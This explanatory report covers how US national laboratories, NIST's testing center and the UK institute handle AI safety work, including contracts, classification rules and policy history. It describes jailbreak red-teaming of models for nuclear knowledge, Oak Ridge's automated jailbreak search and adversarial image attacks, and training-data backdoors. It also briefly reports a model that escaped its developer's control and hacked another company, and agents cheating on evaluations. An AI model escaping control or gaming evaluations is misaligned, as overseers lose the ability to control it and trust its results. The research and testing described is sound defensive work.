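# The US National Laboratories in AI Safety Research and Their Work with Universities, Companies and the UK AI Security Institute

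## What are the national laboratories, and what does AI safety mean there?

The United States Department of Energy (DOE) has 17 national laboratories. Several, including Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, began as parts of the wartime project to build the atomic bomb. The laboratories' work now ranges from particle physics and power grids to maintaining the nuclear arsenal. In recent years they have also taken up AI safety research, and some of them test commercial AI models for knowledge that could help somebody build a weapon. Companies and universities also test models, but they mostly lack both the staff who know classified weapons science and the computers on which those staff may lawfully discuss it.

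### Who owns, runs and pays for the laboratories

The government owns the 17 laboratories, but contractors run 16 of them, according to a commission that reviewed the system for the Department of Energy (2015). The government itself runs the National Energy Technology Laboratory, according to the council of laboratory directors (NLDC, 2020). The contractors are universities, nonprofit bodies or companies set up for the purpose. For example, Stanford University runs the SLAC accelerator laboratory, and a partnership called Triad runs Los Alamos.

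DOE hires such an operator under a management and operating contract. The department's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts* explains that the government sets research objectives and controls security, safety and spending, while the contractor handles daily operations. A scientist who tests an AI model at Los Alamos therefore works for Triad and is not a civil servant. Many federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply to her, which helps the laboratory compete with AI companies for staff.

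Each of the 16 is legally a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo, 2026), a Congressional Research Service report, describes the rules for these centers. An agency may create an FFRDC only for a long-term research need that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as well. The center may see government and supplier data, including proprietary data, that an ordinary contractor would not. In return, it must act in the public interest, stay free of conflicts of interest and fully disclose its activities to its sponsoring agency. It may not use its privileged access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts, although its parent organization may compete for them. It may work for other agencies only when the private sector cannot do the work.

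These rules give a developer that shows an unreleased AI model to a laboratory some assurance that the laboratory will not bid against it. They also prevent a laboratory from offering general AI testing, because it has to show that the job needs something private firms do not have. That is easy to show when a test requires knowledge of nuclear weapons, but it would be nearly impossible for a test of whether a chatbot gives sound tax advice.

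FFRDC contracts run for up to five years at a time, and DOE can renew them. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964. But DOE sometimes changes the operator. In 2018 it gave the Los Alamos contract to Triad after health and safety problems under the previous contractor, though the University of California belonged to both the old and new teams.

The vast majority of the laboratories' money comes from Congress. Gallo lists what each FFRDC spent on federally funded research and development in fiscal year 2024, and the DOE entries add up to about $21.3 billion.

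| Group | Laboratories | Federally funded R&D, fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) | Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Sandia | $10.7 billion |
| DOE Office of Science | Ames, Argonne, Brookhaven, Fermi, Jefferson, Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Princeton Plasma Physics, SLAC | $7.9 billion |
| Other contractor-run laboratories | Idaho, Rockies (formerly National Renewable Energy Laboratory), Savannah River | $2.7 billion |
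| Government-run | National Energy Technology Laboratory | Not an FFRDC, so not in the list |

Three laboratories thus receive half of the total. They belong to the NNSA, the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, and secrecy shapes how they work. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that their classified weapons systems are on closed networks with no outside connection. The unclassified research around those systems is less isolated, and CSIS worries that an intruder seeking a company's AI model might obtain information close to nuclear secrets. The Office of Science laboratories have a more open culture, and much of their work is providing accelerators, microscopes and supercomputers to outside researchers who intend to publish. Among them, Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest also do classified work.

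Observers disagree about how much freedom the contractors have. Gallo cites a 2013 report by three think tanks, including the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress, which complained that DOE's site offices approve in advance, and then double-check, decisions that laboratory managers should make. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, is concerned about too little oversight. It has treated DOE's contract management as a high-risk area since the early 1990s, and since 2009 that warning has covered the NNSA's major contracts and projects. Problems at Los Alamos contributed to that concern. Two computer hard drives went missing there in 2000, and in 2004 mishandled classified data and a laser accident closed the laboratory for seven months at a cost of $370 million. A company might reasonably ask about that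 record before sharing the inner workings of an unreleased model.

### Restricted Data, and why outsiders cannot test nuclear knowledge alone

Officials classify most American secrets under a presidential order, but nuclear weapons information is secret by statute. Congress created this category, called Restricted Data, in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which kept the wartime bomb project's strict controls in place in peacetime, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*.

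The current rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018). Restricted Data covers how to design, make or use nuclear weapons, how to produce special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and how to use that material to generate energy, except where DOE has declassified the information or moved it to another category. It is classified as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. New information that fits the definition counts as classified until the director of DOE's Office of Classification rules on it. The director weighs, among other things, whether publication would help terrorists or a hostile state, and whether the information is already so well known that classifying it would discredit the classification system. The director cannot classify information if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy.

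Much nuclear knowledge is open as a result. DOE presumes that basic physics and chemistry, most properties of uranium and plutonium under ordinary conditions, and general descriptions of production processes are unclassified. It presumes that detailed weapon designs and the critical steps in making nuclear material are classified, along with information on how materials behave in a nuclear explosion if it is mainly useful to weapon designers. A model trained on the public internet will have been exposed to plenty of the unclassified information. The worry is that it could infer classified information from this, or combine scattered fragments into something that no single source contains.

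A person can see Restricted Data only with a DOE security clearance, which the department calls an access authorization, and a need to know the particular information. The building must also have a clearance.

Suppose a company asks its own model a hard question about weapon design and gets a confident page of physics. Nobody at the company can check the answer, because the correct one is classified. A university physicist without a clearance can compare it with textbooks, but the textbooks leave out the steps that matter. A physicist with a clearance knows the correct answer but isn't allowed to share it. Regulations prohibit people with access from confirming or expanding on the accuracy of suspected Restricted Data in the open literature, because even a passing comment can show an adversary which of several published claims is true. The rule refers to open literature, not chatbots, but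 a model's answer seems to raise the same problem.

A company that gets good at eliciting correct weapons information could also end up storing material it has no authority to hold. The regulations cover electronic records as well as paper, and DOE may classify information that a private party generated without any government contract. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can do this, in writing and with a notice in the Federal Register, so it is not routine.

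A company can check by itself whether its model refuses nuclear questions and whether it repeats what is in the public literature, but it needs people with security clearances to learn whether the dangerous answers are correct. The AI company Anthropic brought its models to such people in 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the NNSA had been red-teaming Anthropic's Claude models (deliberately trying to make them give up harmful information) since April of that year. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, in a top secret environment, though outsiders have little means of checking this. The two sides have continued the evaluations since, according to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*.

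### The contracts for outside work

Clearances determine who may see what, while the laboratories use a small set of standard agreements to settle who pays and who owns the results. The operating contractor signs these agreements. In Berkeley Lab's template, *LBNL Model CRADA* (2018), the two parties are the Regents of the University of California and an outside "Participant". DOE is not a party, although one of its officials administers the contract under which the university acts.

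A CRADA, or cooperative research and development agreement, is a contract for joint research. The partner may pay the entire cost, but the Department of Energy (DOE) order *DOE Cooperative Research and Development Agreements* (2016) requires it to collaborate in the work as well. In a strategic partnership project, a sponsor pays the laboratory for a defined task, and the laboratory's staff carry it out. DOE formerly called this "work for others", and its *Strategic Partnership Projects* (2018) defines it as work that DOE's own appropriations do not directly fund. Under a user agreement, outside researchers use a laboratory facility themselves. *Guide to Partnering with DOE's National Laboratories* (Furey, Stolworthy and colleagues, 2016) gives the main terms.

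| Form | Who pays | Who owns inventions | What happens to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRADA | Shared, or the partner pays everything | Each side may keep its own; the partner may negotiate an exclusive license to the laboratory's | Protection for up to five years |
| Strategic partnership project, private money | Sponsor, at full cost | Sponsor may take title | Sponsor's proprietary data, with limited exceptions |
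| Strategic partnership project, federal money (such as a grant) | Sponsor, at full cost | Laboratory may take title to its own | Unlimited government rights |
| User agreement, proprietary | User, at an approved rate | User may take title | User may keep it private |
| User agreement, non-proprietary | Each side covers its own costs | Each side may keep its own | Unlimited government rights; users should publish |

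A memorandum of understanding is less binding than the contracts above, and Furey and colleagues do not include it among their ways of working with a laboratory. It usually records what two organizations intend to do together, though some memoranda contain binding clauses, on confidentiality for instance, so its legal effect depends on its wording. It generally transfers no money, assigns no inventions and gives neither side a claim if the other does nothing, so the parties still need one of those contracts before staff can start paid work. News of a memorandum between a laboratory and an AI company is therefore weak evidence that any testing has taken place.

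An invented example shows how much the choice of form matters. A company called Larkfield has built a chatbot for chemists and wants to know whether it would help someone make a nerve agent. The work will take a laboratory one year and cost $600,000, which Larkfield will pay from its own funds.

Under a CRADA, Larkfield also sends two engineers to work with the laboratory's chemists on test questions and a filter that blocks dangerous answers. If a laboratory chemist invents the filter, the laboratory may own it, and Larkfield can negotiate an exclusive license for a given field of use. If Larkfield's engineer invents it, Larkfield may own it. The parties can keep commercially valuable results from the public for up to five years.

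Under a strategic partnership project, Larkfield sends a specification but no engineers. The laboratory can accept the job only if it uses the laboratory's particular facilities or expertise, and a team of chemical weapons specialists would qualify. The laboratory then runs the tests and delivers a report. Larkfield may take title to any inventions, and in many cases it can keep the data proprietary indefinitely, so the public might never learn if the chatbot did badly. If Larkfield paid with federal grant money, the laboratory could claim its own inventions and the government would have unlimited rights in the data.

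Some terms are the same in both versions of the contract. DOE requires either full payment in advance or a payment plan that starts with a reserve of at least 60 days' costs, plus the first 30 days of work in some cases. Under the plan, Larkfield would pay between $100,000 and $150,000 before work starts. The government normally keeps a license to use whatever the laboratory invents. Neither contract loosens the rules on secrecy. DOE lets contractors approve routine CRADAs under a blanket authorization, but this excludes classified work and any work that needs classification guidance, so a test of nuclear weapons knowledge has to go through the slower approval process.

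### Three kinds of work under one name

"AI safety" covers at least three kinds of work, which can be illustrated with a power grid. The first is preventing misuse, such as someone asking a chatbot to help plan an attack on a substation. The second is securing AI systems themselves from attack, for example by stopping someone from tampering with the data behind a model that the grid operator relies on. The third deals with failures that involve no attacker, as when the operator's model cuts power to the wrong district because it has learned to pursue something slightly different from what its operators wanted. Researchers treat this as a problem of reliability or, when they have more capable systems in mind, of alignment. The term "AI security" is no clearer, since people use it both for protecting AI systems and for protecting a country from what AI systems make possible.

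The Department of Energy (DOE) treats AI safety mostly as a matter of preventing misuse. Its overview *Artificial Intelligence* (2024, last revised May 2026) lists four activities under "AI security and reliability". The first is adversarial testing of models, particularly against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and against cyber threats to the power grid. The other three are testbeds (computer systems for trying out new AI hardware and software), tools that protect private data, and assessments of how well models perform at science. The privacy tools help secure systems, and the assessments bear on reliability, at least in the sense of whether a model gets its science right. None of the four addresses models that pursue aims their operators did not give them.

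The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* has the same emphasis. Seven laboratories have dedicated AI testbeds, and DOE runs testbeds at every level of secrecy, from open science to classified data. Teams use them to red-team models on what DOE calls a neutral platform, which can hold sensitive data. The risks DOE names include weapons of mass destruction, cyber security, and broader risks to public safety, the economy and society.

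DOE names the US AI Safety Institute as a partner on the privacy tools. The institute, an AI testing body inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was later renamed CAISI and then CAISSI. Its British counterpart, UK AISI, is the British government's body for AI testing and research. It changed its name from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025.

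## How did US institutions come to work together on AI safety?

Most of the links between the laboratories, NIST and AI companies date from 2023 and 2024. They are based on presidential orders and voluntary agreements, with little basis in legislation, so a new president could undo most of them quickly. Donald Trump revoked the main order in January 2025, but much of the testing continued.

### Research before 2023

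Federal agencies first worried that machine learning systems were too easy to fool. A few stickers on a stop sign could make an image classifier read it as a speed limit sign. In 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, began Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, a program on such attacks. Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led one team. Another group, including IBM, MITRE, Google and the University of Chicago, built a shared testbed and a toolbox of attacks and defenses, and released them in 2021. Researchers could then test new defenses against a common set of attacks instead of ones they had picked themselves.

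The same year, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), DARPA's counterpart for the intelligence agencies, started TrojAI, a program on hidden backdoors in AI models. Someone who tampers with a model's training data can make it behave normally until a trigger appears in its input, such as a colored patch in the corner of an image. Research teams wrote software to detect these backdoors, and a separate group of evaluators tested it on a mixture of poisoned and clean models. NIST, Sandia, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute all worked on the evaluation. So NIST and a national laboratory were testing AI together four years before the US had an AI safety institute, though on small models whose flaws the evaluators had planted.

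DOE was more interested in what AI could do for science than in AI safety. It opened its first AI office, the Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office, in 2019. That year Argonne, Oak Ridge and Lawrence Berkeley hosted "AI for Science" meetings, where laboratory, university and company scientists discussed uses such as designing materials and running experiments. They discussed reliability mainly as a scientific problem, such as how far to trust a model's predictions about conditions its training data do not cover. A second round of workshops in 2022 added energy and national security to the agenda.

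Congress gave this work a legal basis in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which took effect in January 2021. The act requires DOE to run a research program whose aims include more reliable AI methods. It also required NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which NIST published in January 2023. A president cannot revoke an act of Congress, so these duties are more secure than nearly all later measures.

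### Biden's order and the new institute

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Section 4.1(b) made testing AI models a formal duty of DOE. The department had 270 days to plan a set of evaluation tools and testbeds, and then had to carry out the plan as far as its budget allowed. At a minimum, the tools had to assess whether a model could produce output that posed a nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure or energy security threat. They also had to assess the capabilities that AI systems would probably have in the near future.

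DOE also had to develop guardrails against these threats and consult AI companies, universities, civil society groups and outside evaluators. Biden restricted the work to defensive purposes, which was sensible because anyone who learns how to get weapons advice out of a model has also learned how to misuse it. He also told DOE to set up an office to coordinate AI work across its programs and all 17 laboratories, and the department opened its Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies that December. He could not give DOE new money for any of this, because only Congress can appropriate funds.

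The order also required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government, through the Commerce Department. It directed NIST, a Commerce agency, to write guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI. It did not mention an AI safety institute. Vice President Kamala Harris announced one two days later, in the week of Britain's first AI safety summit, and Commerce created US AISI inside NIST to carry out NIST's part of the order. Creating the institute this way was quick, but it meant that a later commerce secretary could rename or reshape it without asking Congress.

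US AISI had no power to make companies submit their models. In August 2024 it signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that, FedScoop reported, allowed it to evaluate their models before and after public release. The agreements gave NIST a regular way to access the companies' unreleased models, in addition to the weapons expertise DOE had brought.

### The 2024 memorandum

Biden's order also called for a national security memorandum on AI, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. He issued the memorandum, which has a classified annex, on 24 October 2024. It connected the laboratories and US AISI much more closely than the order had.

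US AISI became the companies' main point of contact in government and took charge of voluntary, unclassified testing. Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a law firm's summary, lists the risks US AISI had to assess: cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, system autonomy (roughly, what a model can do without human direction), human rights, civil rights and civil liberties. DOE was given nuclear risks, and other agencies could still run their own tests.

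The NNSA had 120 days to develop a way to test quickly and systematically whether AI models create or worsen nuclear and radiological risks. It had to work with US AISI and the National Security Agency, according to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*. R Street Institute's *Cybersecurity Implications of the First-Ever U.S. National Security Memorandum* reports that DOE had to maintain classified and unclassified testing facilities, conduct red-teaming, and arrange for the secure transfer of models. Secure transfer matters to developers because anyone who copies a model's files has the model. DOE also had to give the president an annual report on the nuclear and radiological risks of AI, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

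Biology needed a different arrangement because only some tests of biological weapons knowledge could be unclassified. According to the Center for Health Security (2024) at Johns Hopkins University, DOE, the Department of Homeland Security and US AISI had 210 days to jointly write a roadmap for classified evaluations, including safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for an attempt to develop weapons.

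Every agency that conducted or funded AI safety tests also had to share the results with US AISI within 30 days of finishing, according to JD Supra's *President Biden Signs First National Security Memorandum Focused on AI*. On paper, this may have been the most useful link between the institutions, because US AISI could not test AI models for nuclear risks itself but dealt with the companies that would have to fix any problems the tests found. In November 2024, DOE and Commerce signed an agreement to work together on AI safety, and US AISI convened the TRAINS Taskforce, which brought the testing agencies into one group.

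Biden left office on 20 January 2025, before most of the memorandum's deadlines. The NNSA's 120-day deadline fell on 21 February, US AISI's guidance for developers was due on 22 April, and the biological roadmap was due on 22 May. The new administration had to decide how much of the plan to finish.

### What survived the revocation

The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal what it called "Joe Biden's dangerous executive order", according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which required officials to review everything done under Biden's order and undo anything that hindered American leadership in AI. Trump later called the earlier policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry" in the White House's *ENSURING A NATIONAL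 POLICY FRAMEWORK FOR ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE* (2025).

Companies no longer had to report their test results, and DOE was no longer under presidential instruction to develop evaluation tools. But DOE had already built testbeds, the NNSA was already testing Claude, and US AISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were voluntary and did not depend on the order. The memorandum was separate, so it did not automatically lapse with the order, although Trump told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda.

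In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed US AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". But FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* concluded that the center's main role was "more or less the same". It would still evaluate models, make voluntary agreements with developers and coordinate testing with other agencies.

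Trump published *America's AI Action Plan* the next month. The plan has more about testing than the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a later AI order suggests, which sums it up as a call to remove onerous regulations. It recommends that CAISI evaluate frontier models for national security risks, together with agencies that have expertise in cyber attacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It also recommends that DOE and the National Science Foundation (NSF) invest in AI testbeds, and that DARPA, CAISI and NSF run a research program on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and resistance to attack. Researchers who worry about badly aligned AI had been asking for this kind of work for years. The plan also recommends that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework. The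 plan itself provides no money for any of these recommendations.

The agreements with companies survived too, but their terms changed. In May 2026 CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it had already renegotiated the earlier ones to match Lutnick's instructions and the action plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and staff from other agencies may take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

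Meanwhile, Trump gave the laboratories a larger role in using AI. In November 2025 he launched the Genesis Mission, which relies on the laboratories' scientists, computers and data to speed up research, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025).

### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". The full text is in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. The order covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but agencies do not have to alter existing regulations, contracts or grants, so a laboratory's existing agreement with an AI company can keep its old wording.

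"Super intelligence" has the same legal meaning as "artificial intelligence", the term it replaces. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* traces the definition to the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, and only Congress can change it. Trump's science adviser has 60 days to propose a new definition. For now, the order "changes very little", according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. The new term may still confuse readers, because it covers even ordinary spam filters in federal documents, while AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human.

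CAISI accordingly changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. News agencies were using the new name by 12 October.

Trump also created a body above the testing agencies, the "Super Intelligence Force", to coordinate federal AI policy. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. According to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. Clayton's appointment matters for testing because the intelligence agencies had reportedly sought a greater role in evaluating advanced models, as Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI* notes.

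The force has 120 days to report on AI risks, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists biosecurity and energy infrastructure among the force's topics, and the laboratories study both. The charter reportedly also covers whether AI companies should be legally required to report security breaches and hacking incidents to the government. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. None of the members named in these reports comes from DOE or a national laboratory, even though the force will consider energy systems and weapons risks. It might still consult the laboratories, but their role is unclear.

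CAISSI's own position became less certain in the same weeks. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, according to the same report, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the center. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources and they differ on how formal the change is, but both describe CAISSI officials reporting to the White House.

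The November story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), also reports that CAISSI has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. Critics fear that White House staff could change or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the center more influence and money. The concern about money is reasonable, since CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Without published results, outsiders cannot tell whether the critics are right.

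Congress may make the center harder to reorganize by establishing it in law. A bipartisan bill to do so passed the House science committee unanimously in June 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The bill would provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the center will need closer to $100 million.

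### Was safety abandoned?

The word "safety" was removed from US AISI's name in 2025. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that it was also removed from the name of NIST's outside consortium of companies and universities in May 2026. The center's duties are better evidence of its work than its name is. The table compares US AISI's duties in the 2024 memorandum with those Lutnick gave CAISI in June 2025 and those on the center's current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

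| Duty | US AISI, October 2024 | CAISI, June 2025 | CAISSI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main government contact for AI developers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Voluntary testing of commercial models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Named | Named | Named |
| Nuclear risks | Left to DOE | Not named; coordinates with DOE | Not named; coordinates with DOE |
| System autonomy | Named | Not named | Not named |
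| Human rights, civil rights and civil liberties | Named | Not named | Not named |
| Guidance for developers | Safety, security and trustworthiness | Security | Security |
| Receiving other agencies' test results within 30 days | Yes | Not named | Not named |
| Assessing adversaries' AI systems | Not named | Added | Kept |
| Opposing burdensome foreign regulation of US technology | Not named | Added | Kept |

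The first renaming matters more than the second, from CAISI to CAISSI, which barely changed the mandate. CAISSI's duties are almost word for word those of CAISI, with "SI" in place of "AI".

FedScoop's view that the role stayed much the same is right about the center's core work. Developers still take unreleased models there for government testing, and the center still tests whether models can help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons. The phrase "primary point of contact" also comes from the Biden years. The 2024 and 2026 mandates differ little on the risk that terrorists will use a chatbot to make a pathogen.

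Someone worried about discrimination would see a large change. Civil rights and civil liberties are gone from the list, and guidance for developers now deals only with security. Rights may never have been a large part of the program, since they don't appear in the summary of US AISI's main tests in 2024 by Lawfare, which covers national security law. But the later mandates removed them altogether, so the claim that the government abandoned safety is fair on this subject.

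CAISSI could probably test for loss of control under its present mandate, but nobody has told it to. Its instructions are to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The words "such as" leave the list open, though a strict reading of "demonstrable" could exclude a model that escapes its operators' control, which many officials regarded as speculative in 2025. The risk has since become less speculative. At a House hearing in July 2026, Obernolte cited OpenAI's disclosure that it had lost control of one of its models, which then hacked the AI company Hugging Face. CAISSI staff have also written about AI agents that cheat on evaluations, a problem that involves no outside attacker.

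The center now also assesses foreign models for hidden backdoors and political influence, and in 2026 it published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. Its funding remains $10 million, the same amount Congress provided in each of the two previous years. The added work may take staff away from testing American models, which is still one of the center's duties.

The laboratories' share of the work has changed least, probably because both administrations cared about weapons. DOE still lists testing models for weapons threats among its AI activities, as it did under Biden. The laboratories' link back to CAISI, the NIST center that deals with model developers, is weaker. CAISI's duties include coordinating with DOE on evaluations, but they contain no equivalent of the 30-day rule, so a laboratory that finds a problem in a commercial model has no stated deadline for telling CAISI.

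## What AI safety research do the laboratories do themselves?

Besides testing commercial models for other agencies, the laboratories do their own AI safety research. Most of it is about either attackers tampering with AI systems or models making mistakes in scientific and engineering work. Little of the published research is about models that might escape human control.

This research has several sources of funding. DOE's Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response (CESER) sponsors much of the work on power grids. Laboratories also fund ideas from their own scientists through the Laboratory Directed Research and Development program, so they can start on a safety problem before any agency asks them to.

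### Attacks on AI systems

Oak Ridge has the laboratories' best-known AI safety program, the Center for AI Security Research (CAISER). It announced the center in September 2023 (Ballard, 2023, *ORNL launches new Center for AI Security Research*), a month before Biden's executive order made AI testing a formal duty of DOE. The Air Force Research Laboratory and the Department of Homeland Security were early partners, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL launches Center for AI Security Research to study AI's impacts*.

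The center's first subjects were AI for cybersecurity, biometrics (such as face recognition), the analysis of satellite images and maps, and nuclear nonproliferation, all areas in which Oak Ridge already had experts. Chatbots were not on the list, and the laboratory mentioned ChatGPT mainly as a source of deepfakes. CAISER has since taken up language models, but Oak Ridge's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence* also lists drones, cyber defense systems and models small enough to run on a microcontroller.

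Its Lantern tool is for attacks on image models. Researchers showed in 2013 that a change to an image too small for a person to notice can completely change a model's answer. A model f is robust at an image x, up to a limit ε, if f(x + δ) = f(x) for every alteration δ no larger than ε. An attacker looks for an alteration within that limit that changes the model's answer.

Academic papers usually report an attack success rate, which researchers measure by running one attack on a large set of images and counting how often the model gets the altered versions wrong. Young, Brogan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lantern* that real attackers seldom work like this. Somebody who wants to fool a face recognition system has one photograph to alter and will keep adjusting the attack until it works. A low average success rate may therefore understate the risk.

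Lantern lets a user work the way such an attacker would. She picks a model, uploads an image, chooses an attack and marks the part of the image it may change. The tool displays the original, the altered image and the difference between them, and she can change the settings and try again. The attacks come from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library partly funded by DARPA that includes more than 30 attacks of this type. Oak Ridge paid for Lantern from its own research fund.

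Young and colleagues demonstrate the tool twice. They first try to make a model mistake a minivan for a sports car by altering only the area around the bumper. They report success, although they also write that the model classified the altered image as a minivan, presumably a slip. They then attack a face recognition model. With the default settings, the alteration was plainly visible once ε exceeded 0.1. After they adjusted other settings, including how the tool measures the size of a change, the attack was more effective and harder to see. Two demonstrations can show that the tool works, but are too few to establish how much hand-tuning usually improves an attack. The developers want to add more quantitative results later.

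CAISER's director, Edmon Begoli, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure* that people need months to assess a model by hand, while an agency may want to deploy it within one month. CAISER's faster method is Photon, a program that runs on Frontier, Oak Ridge's largest supercomputer, and automates the search for weaknesses. Jamison (2026), in *ORNL Develops Photon Framework to Detect AI Vulnerabilities at Scale*, reported its release in March 2026.

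Photon grew out of DeepHyper, an existing program for finding the best settings for training a neural network. Both programs search a huge number of possible settings for the ones that score highest, and Photon scores settings by how much damage they do to a model. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Photon framework scales AI vulnerability discovery* describes the process. Photon starts with attacks from the published literature and refines those that work on the target model, while continuing to look for new weaknesses. Many copies of the search run at once and share what they find, so each can build on the others' progress. Photon stops when it can no longer make the model perform worse.

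Photon can try 60,000 jailbreak prompts an hour on Frontier. These prompts are meant to get a model to do something its developer has blocked. Photon kept 1,920 graphics processors busy more than 95 percent of the time, which is hard to do at that scale. Oak Ridge estimates that human testers might need years to match Photon. These figures all measure speed, but the laboratory does not give the share of prompts that succeeded or name the models Photon attacked. It is therefore hard to tell whether Photon finds weaknesses that a good human team would miss.

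Oak Ridge researchers also work on defenses. They co-wrote *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics* (2026), with support from the National Science Foundation and DOE's Office of Science. Language models represent text as lists of numbers called embeddings, and the paper is about classifying prompts and responses by how these numbers change. DMD, or dynamic mode decomposition, is a technique from the study of fluids. It finds a matrix that roughly gives the next state of a system when multiplied by the current one, and uses it to break the system's motion into simple patterns that grow, fade or repeat. If unsafe exchanges have different patterns from safe ones, a filter could detect them without a list of forbidden words.

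### Models that fail without an attacker

Many uses of AI at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory are "high regret", meaning that a wrong decision could endanger people or cost a lot of money. The laboratory therefore wants mathematical guarantees about how a model will behave, rather than just good average results. Bhavya Kailkhura, who leads the "Safe and Responsible AI" area at its Data Science Institute, worries about users as well as attackers. He notes in the laboratory's *Shaping the future of responsible AI for national security and scientific discovery* that people create risks when they misunderstand how a model works or where it is likely to fail.

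By 2022 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had used its internal research fund to develop models that are provably robust to many kinds of distribution shift. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it processes in use, which can arise when a sensor ages or the weather is unusual. The laboratory's *Safe and Trustworthy Machine Learning* claims that the work paved the way for models that are "foolproof to intentional perturbations". This claim seems too strong, because a proof covers only the changes that the researchers defined in advance, and an attacker can try others.

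Livermore staff later turned to language models. In the 2024 study *Decoding Compressed Trust*, James Diffenderfer, Brian Bartoldson, Kailkhura and university colleagues examined how shrinking a model to run faster affects its trustworthiness. According to the laboratory, they applied five compression techniques to leading models. Some were forms of pruning, which removes parameters that seem unnecessary, and others were forms of quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer digits. Quantization generally harmed trustworthiness less than pruning did. This matters at the laboratory because research projects may want a small model on their own machines, and staff cannot assume that test results from the full-size model hold for a compressed copy.

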